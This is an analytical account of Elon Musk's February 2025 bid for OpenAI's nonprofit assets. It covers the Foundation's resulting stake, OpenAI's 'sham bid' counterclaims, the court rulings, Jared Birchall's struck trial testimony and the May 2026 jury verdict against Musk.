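Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the nonprofit's assets with. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI at the 2026 trial, compared the nonprofit's roughly $200 billion with the $60 million from which he said it had grown. By that measure, the nonprofit did extremely well. Critics instead compare its assets with what it was already entitled to. This is the right comparison for judging an exchange, because the nonprofit had owned the claim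 on later growth since 2019.

Critics were more positive about control. Mowshowitz was "reasonably happy" with the new provisions, if OpenAI honoured them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions to the attorneys general and called the revised plan a "substantial improvement" on the original, but still found it contrary to the charitable mission.

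### The final stake and Musk's offer

In dollars, the Foundation did better than the $97.375 billion bid. Its stake was worth $130 billion at closing, a third more, and its holdings have grown since. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values them on 31 December 2025 at $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant. The figures became public in December 2026 through the Foundation's tax filing, according to TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site. At the trial in May 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, the company's lawyer put the Foundation's assets at roughly $200 billion. The Foundation's 26% share is as of closing, and later sales of new shares would reduce it.

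As a percentage of OpenAI's value, Musk's bid was higher than the stake the Foundation received. The bid equalled 37% of the $260 billion valuation, or 32% of the $300 billion one, and the Foundation got 26%. At a $500 billion valuation, the bid's percentages would have been worth $187 billion and $162 billion. But the Foundation kept control, which Musk's group would have taken, and it also has the warrant. Its stake is in shares, whereas Musk's group proposed cash. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that much of the $130 billion exists on paper and is not available for grants. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

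OpenAI's later growth can't settle whether $97.4 billion was a fair price in February 2025, because a buyer then would have had to risk that growth never happening. The nonprofit also didn't need better terms for its stake to become worth more than the bid. Once OpenAI was worth $500 billion, any stake above 19.5% exceeded the bid, including the 25% that The Information had reported four months before Musk's letter.

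That near-match between 25% and 26% is one reason to doubt that the bid improved the terms. Another is that none of the official accounts credits it. Jennings pointed to her own negotiations and Bonta's, and Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made "several changes" after talks with their offices. OpenAI had reason not to credit Musk, and the bid may have made a payment of $30 billion harder to defend in private, but there is no public evidence that it did.

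## Whether the bid was a genuine offer

Musk's group could have made the bid to buy the nonprofit's assets, to set a minimum price for them, to disrupt a competitor, or for more than one of these reasons. A rival who wanted OpenAI's technology would probably also have welcomed a stall in its fundraising, and a high offer might force OpenAI to pay its charity more whether or not the board accepted it.

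The offer was genuine if the group was ready to pay had the board said yes, even if it hoped for a refusal or had other aims. An honest attempt to set a minimum price depends on that readiness, because a figure that nobody intends to pay is not evidence of what a market would pay. The bid could disrupt OpenAI even without it, since investors and employees can't tell from outside whether a bidder is serious.

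Before spending $97 billion, buyers normally produce written commitments from investors, a valuation, and messages among themselves about their plans for the business. These documents would answer most of the question of whether the bid was genuine, but almost none are public. Serious buyers also tend to return with better terms after a refusal, and Musk's group does not appear to have done so. The remaining evidence is mostly OpenAI's allegations, statements by a few members of the group, and the arguments Musk's lawyers made in response.

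### OpenAI's countersuit

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI filed two counterclaims against Musk and xAI, calling the offer a "sham bid". One alleged unfair competition under California law. The other alleged tortious interference, or wrongful disruption of OpenAI's business relationships, with investors, employees and customers. OpenAI asked for damages and a court order against any repetition.

OpenAI alleges that the letter came with no evidence of financing, and the letter offered none beyond a statement that the deal would not depend on third-party debt. Musk is the world's richest man, but most of his wealth is in shares of his companies, and xAI, the first bidder named, valued itself at only $80 billion in late March 2025. Other investors would therefore have had to supply a great deal of cash. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, later testified that he called possible investors and referred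 them to lawyers, so there was at least some effort to find partners.

OpenAI also points out that the price in the letter was based partly on financial projections, which OpenAI says it had never published or given to any of the named bidders. The bidders claimed less than this suggests, since their letter mentioned only a "limited review" of whatever information they could get. But Birchall testified that, as far as he knew, nobody in the group had documents from inside the company, which supports OpenAI's main point. Uninvited bidders usually lack such documents, so this shows that the valuation rested on little information, not that the offer was false.

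According to OpenAI, Toberoff gave the letter to the *Wall Street Journal* before it reached the board. Hostile bidders often go public early because shareholders who like the price can pressure the directors or sell their shares without board approval. OpenAI, Inc. has no shareholders, so publicity could influence only OpenAI's investors and employees, and the attorneys general who were reviewing the restructuring. Going to the press first therefore made more sense as a way to affect the restructuring or unsettle OpenAI than to complete a purchase.

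Ron Baron, whose firm was one of the bidders, probably hurt the bid's credibility more than OpenAI's lawyers could have alone. By OpenAI's account, he became flustered when CNBC asked him about the bid, and admitted that he had done very little work on it and had committed only $5 million. That is about 0.005% of the price. OpenAI alleges he also suggested that someone had pitched the bid to him as a way to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. In its countersuit, OpenAI adds that this pitch "plainly" came from Musk, which is an inference.

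Baron, a fund manager, may have been using "discovery" loosely to mean the inspection that comes before any acquisition, rather than in its legal sense of the compulsory exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. Even so, he was apparently describing the inspection as the goal. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and ran a competitor that would have seen the same records, so he had two reasons to want the inspection even if he never bought anything.

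The allegation about the price is much weaker. OpenAI asserts that the figure was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*, but its only support is an opinion column in the *Guardian*. The actual price was $97.375 billion, which gives 974 only when rounded to $97.4 billion. Birchall testified that he got the number from the legal team, not from Musk. Even if the price was a joke, that would be little evidence against the offer being genuine, because Musk ended up paying the $54.20 a share he offered for Twitter in 2022, a price widely taken as a reference to cannabis.

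OpenAI relies largely on timing to show that Musk intended the bid to disrupt it. The letter arrived six days after the hearing on Musk's request to block the restructuring, while OpenAI was raising money and talking to both attorneys general. OpenAI also alleges that in January 2025 Musk privately urged investors to stay out of Stargate, its data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank. If he did, he was trying to cut off OpenAI's funding weeks before he offered to buy its parent.

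It is less clear that the bid harmed OpenAI. The company lists adviser fees and staff time, which are plausible, and higher costs in dealing with investors. But it announced a funding round at a $300 billion valuation seven weeks after the bid, and it alleges in its countersuit only that the bid "may ultimately raise" its cost of capital.

OpenAI's countersuit complains that Musk was publicly trying to raise the minimum value of the nonprofit's interest, which would complicate the restructuring. Musk's side later gave much the same purpose as its justification. Both sides therefore agree that the bid was at least partly about the valuation, but they disagree about whether a competitor may try to influence it this way and whether real money backed the bid.

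### The ruling of 12 August 2025

Musk's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the counterclaims, or at least postpone them. They relied mainly on legal protections rather than rebutting each allegation. MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025) reports that they argued two doctrines covered Musk's communications with government officials and opposing lawyers. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine generally protects people who petition the government, even if they hope to hurt a competitor. California's litigation privilege protects statements made in connection with a lawsuit from most claims for damages.

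The litigation privilege lets people speak freely to a court and to their opponents without fearing another lawsuit. Gonzalez Rogers found that it did not cover Musk's promotion of the bid in the media, which was too far removed from advocacy in court, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). It therefore matters legally whether Toberoff went to the *Journal* first, because a story given to a newspaper looks much less like part of a lawsuit than a litigator's letter to the other side.

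*Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) reported that both counterclaims survived. In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's racketeering claims against OpenAI and Microsoft.

The judge did not find that the bid was a sham. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. In *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, Sophia therefore describes the allegations as legally sufficient to proceed. OpenAI would still have had to prove them.

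### The search for documents and the approach to Zuckerberg

In August 2025 OpenAI told the court that Musk had tried to bring Zuckerberg into the bid, and asked it to order Meta to produce its documents about any offer. Meta replied that OpenAI should get them from Musk, and Musk's lawyers also asked the court to refuse the request, according to TRT World's *Musk seeks to block OpenAI from accessing Meta docs in legal fight* (2025).

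Musk's approach to Zuckerberg is some of the better evidence that he wanted to buy. He made it in a private text, with no audience to impress, and Meta was one of the few companies that could have paid a large part of the price. He also asked about "the OpenAI IP", as someone who wanted the technology would. But Meta competes with OpenAI too, so the text could also have been part of an attempt by two rivals to weaken a third. Zuckerberg's refusal to join left Musk's group without a partner of that size.

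In a filing quoted by Malay Mail (2025), OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Musk and his co-plaintiffs had explained their lack of documents about the bid by saying that their communications were "primarily oral". OpenAI argued that, if that was true, it had even more reason to question Musk, the other bidders and a representative of xAI under oath.

The lack of written records of the investors' contributions counts against the view that the group was ready to pay. Seven named investors were proposing to pay $97 billion in cash, and it is hard to believe that any of them had settled on a serious contribution without writing something down. However, the letter of intent came at an early stage, and people do arrange things by telephone. The lack of records also doesn't rule out that Musk would have sought the money if OpenAI had accepted.

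On 29 August, a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for the trial judge, ruled that OpenAI would have to wait to gather evidence about the offer and Meta's role (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). As a result, OpenAI had not had a full chance to investigate the bid when the trial began the following April.

### Birchall's testimony

The bid came up twice on 30 April 2026. Savitt, cross-examining Musk, brought out that Musk had proposed to buy OpenAI's assets together with several for-profit investors. The Mendocino Voice (2026) took this to imply that Musk meant to run them as a business, not a charity. Savitt also got Musk to confirm that xAI was a for-profit company and had not open-sourced its most current models. This fits badly with Musk's public talk of returning OpenAI to open source, but it is no reason to think he didn't want to own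 OpenAI.

Birchall testified later that day. Near the end of his questioning by Musk's lawyer, a colleague handed the lawyer a note, and the lawyer asked Birchall whether he was familiar with xAI's bid. According to The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman happened while the jury was*, Birchall answered that Altman was "on both sides of the table", negotiating for both the nonprofit and the for-profit and trying to discount the nonprofit's assets. He said the group had made its offer to account properly for the assets' value and "create a market bid" that the attorney general would have to consider.

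This answer is the clearest statement of purpose from Musk's side, and it matches Toberoff's request for an auction a month before the bid. OpenAI's lawyers objected to it, and Gonzalez Rogers struck it because Birchall had not established how he knew any of it. Musk's lawyers then questioned him about the subject again in smaller steps. Bradley Wilson, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked how much of his account came from anyone other than lawyers, and Birchall said he would have trouble separating what lawyers had told him from what he had learned elsewhere. He conceded that he had no first-hand knowledge of the bid, according to the live trial coverage that accompanies Lawler's *Here’s how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up*. Wilson asked the judge to strike everything Birchall had said about it.

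Gonzalez Rogers sent the jury home early and questioned Birchall herself. He said that he had called each member of the consortium to ask whether they wanted to join Musk, and that Musk and his associates had longstanding relationships with them. He had given them no numbers apart from the total. He did not remember who had chosen that total, and could not recall anyone other than Toberoff working on the analysis behind it. He also said he did not remember discussing the bid with Musk.

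The judge found it hard to accept that he could help raise such a sum and remember so little. She told him he "must have been very convincing" in his calls to investors but was "not very convincing today."

She also asked whether a lawyer had told him that the bid was part of the litigation. Birchall said no, it was strictly a business deal. His answer weakened an objection by Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, who had opposed questions about the bid at a pre-trial deposition on the ground that the communications were privileged. Conversations about a business deal generally are not. Tying the bid to the lawsuit would have strengthened the privilege claim but made it harder to present the bid as an ordinary purchase.

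Reporters differed on how the bid came into the trial. *The Verge* traced it to the note, which Toberoff eventually admitted writing after another lawyer had attributed it to a junior colleague. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, wrote that Musk's team had already allowed the subject in by not objecting to a document during Musk's cross-examination. Both accounts could be right, since one lapse may have led to the other.

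The next day Gonzalez Rogers said she would strike Birchall's testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it (Swift, 2026, *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck*). She called the testimony a "waste of time" and told Toberoff that he "shouldn't throw young lawyers under the bus" (Atkins, 2026, *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty*).

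A historian can still consider Birchall's testimony, although the judge struck it and jurors had to disregard it. He knew about his own calls, and his description of them suggests that Musk's circle quickly assembled a group among friends, around a price from a litigation lawyer. His account of the bid's purpose deserves less weight, because he may only have been repeating what lawyers had told him, and because the purpose he gave was the most respectable motive available to Musk's side. Even so, that account is easier to believe than a plain wish to buy, given the request for an auction and Musk's offer to withdraw if OpenAI kept its assets.

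### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously against Musk. They found that he had sued after the statute of limitations had expired. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the jury's role was advisory, and that Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day.

The deadline depended on when Musk had grounds to sue over OpenAI's earlier conduct, so the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The February 2025 bid could not have affected whether a lawsuit filed in 2024 was timely. Savitt said in his opening argument that it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor" (Time, 2026). The jury agreed that it was too late but made no finding about whether Musk was trying to harm a competitor, with the bid or otherwise.

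Musk said on social media that he planned to appeal, according to KTVU. An appeal over the deadline would not address the bid either. OpenAI's counterclaims could lead to a ruling on the bid, because they require a court to decide what Musk and xAI intended. But no court appears to have publicly ruled on their merits since Gonzalez Rogers let them proceed in August 2025.
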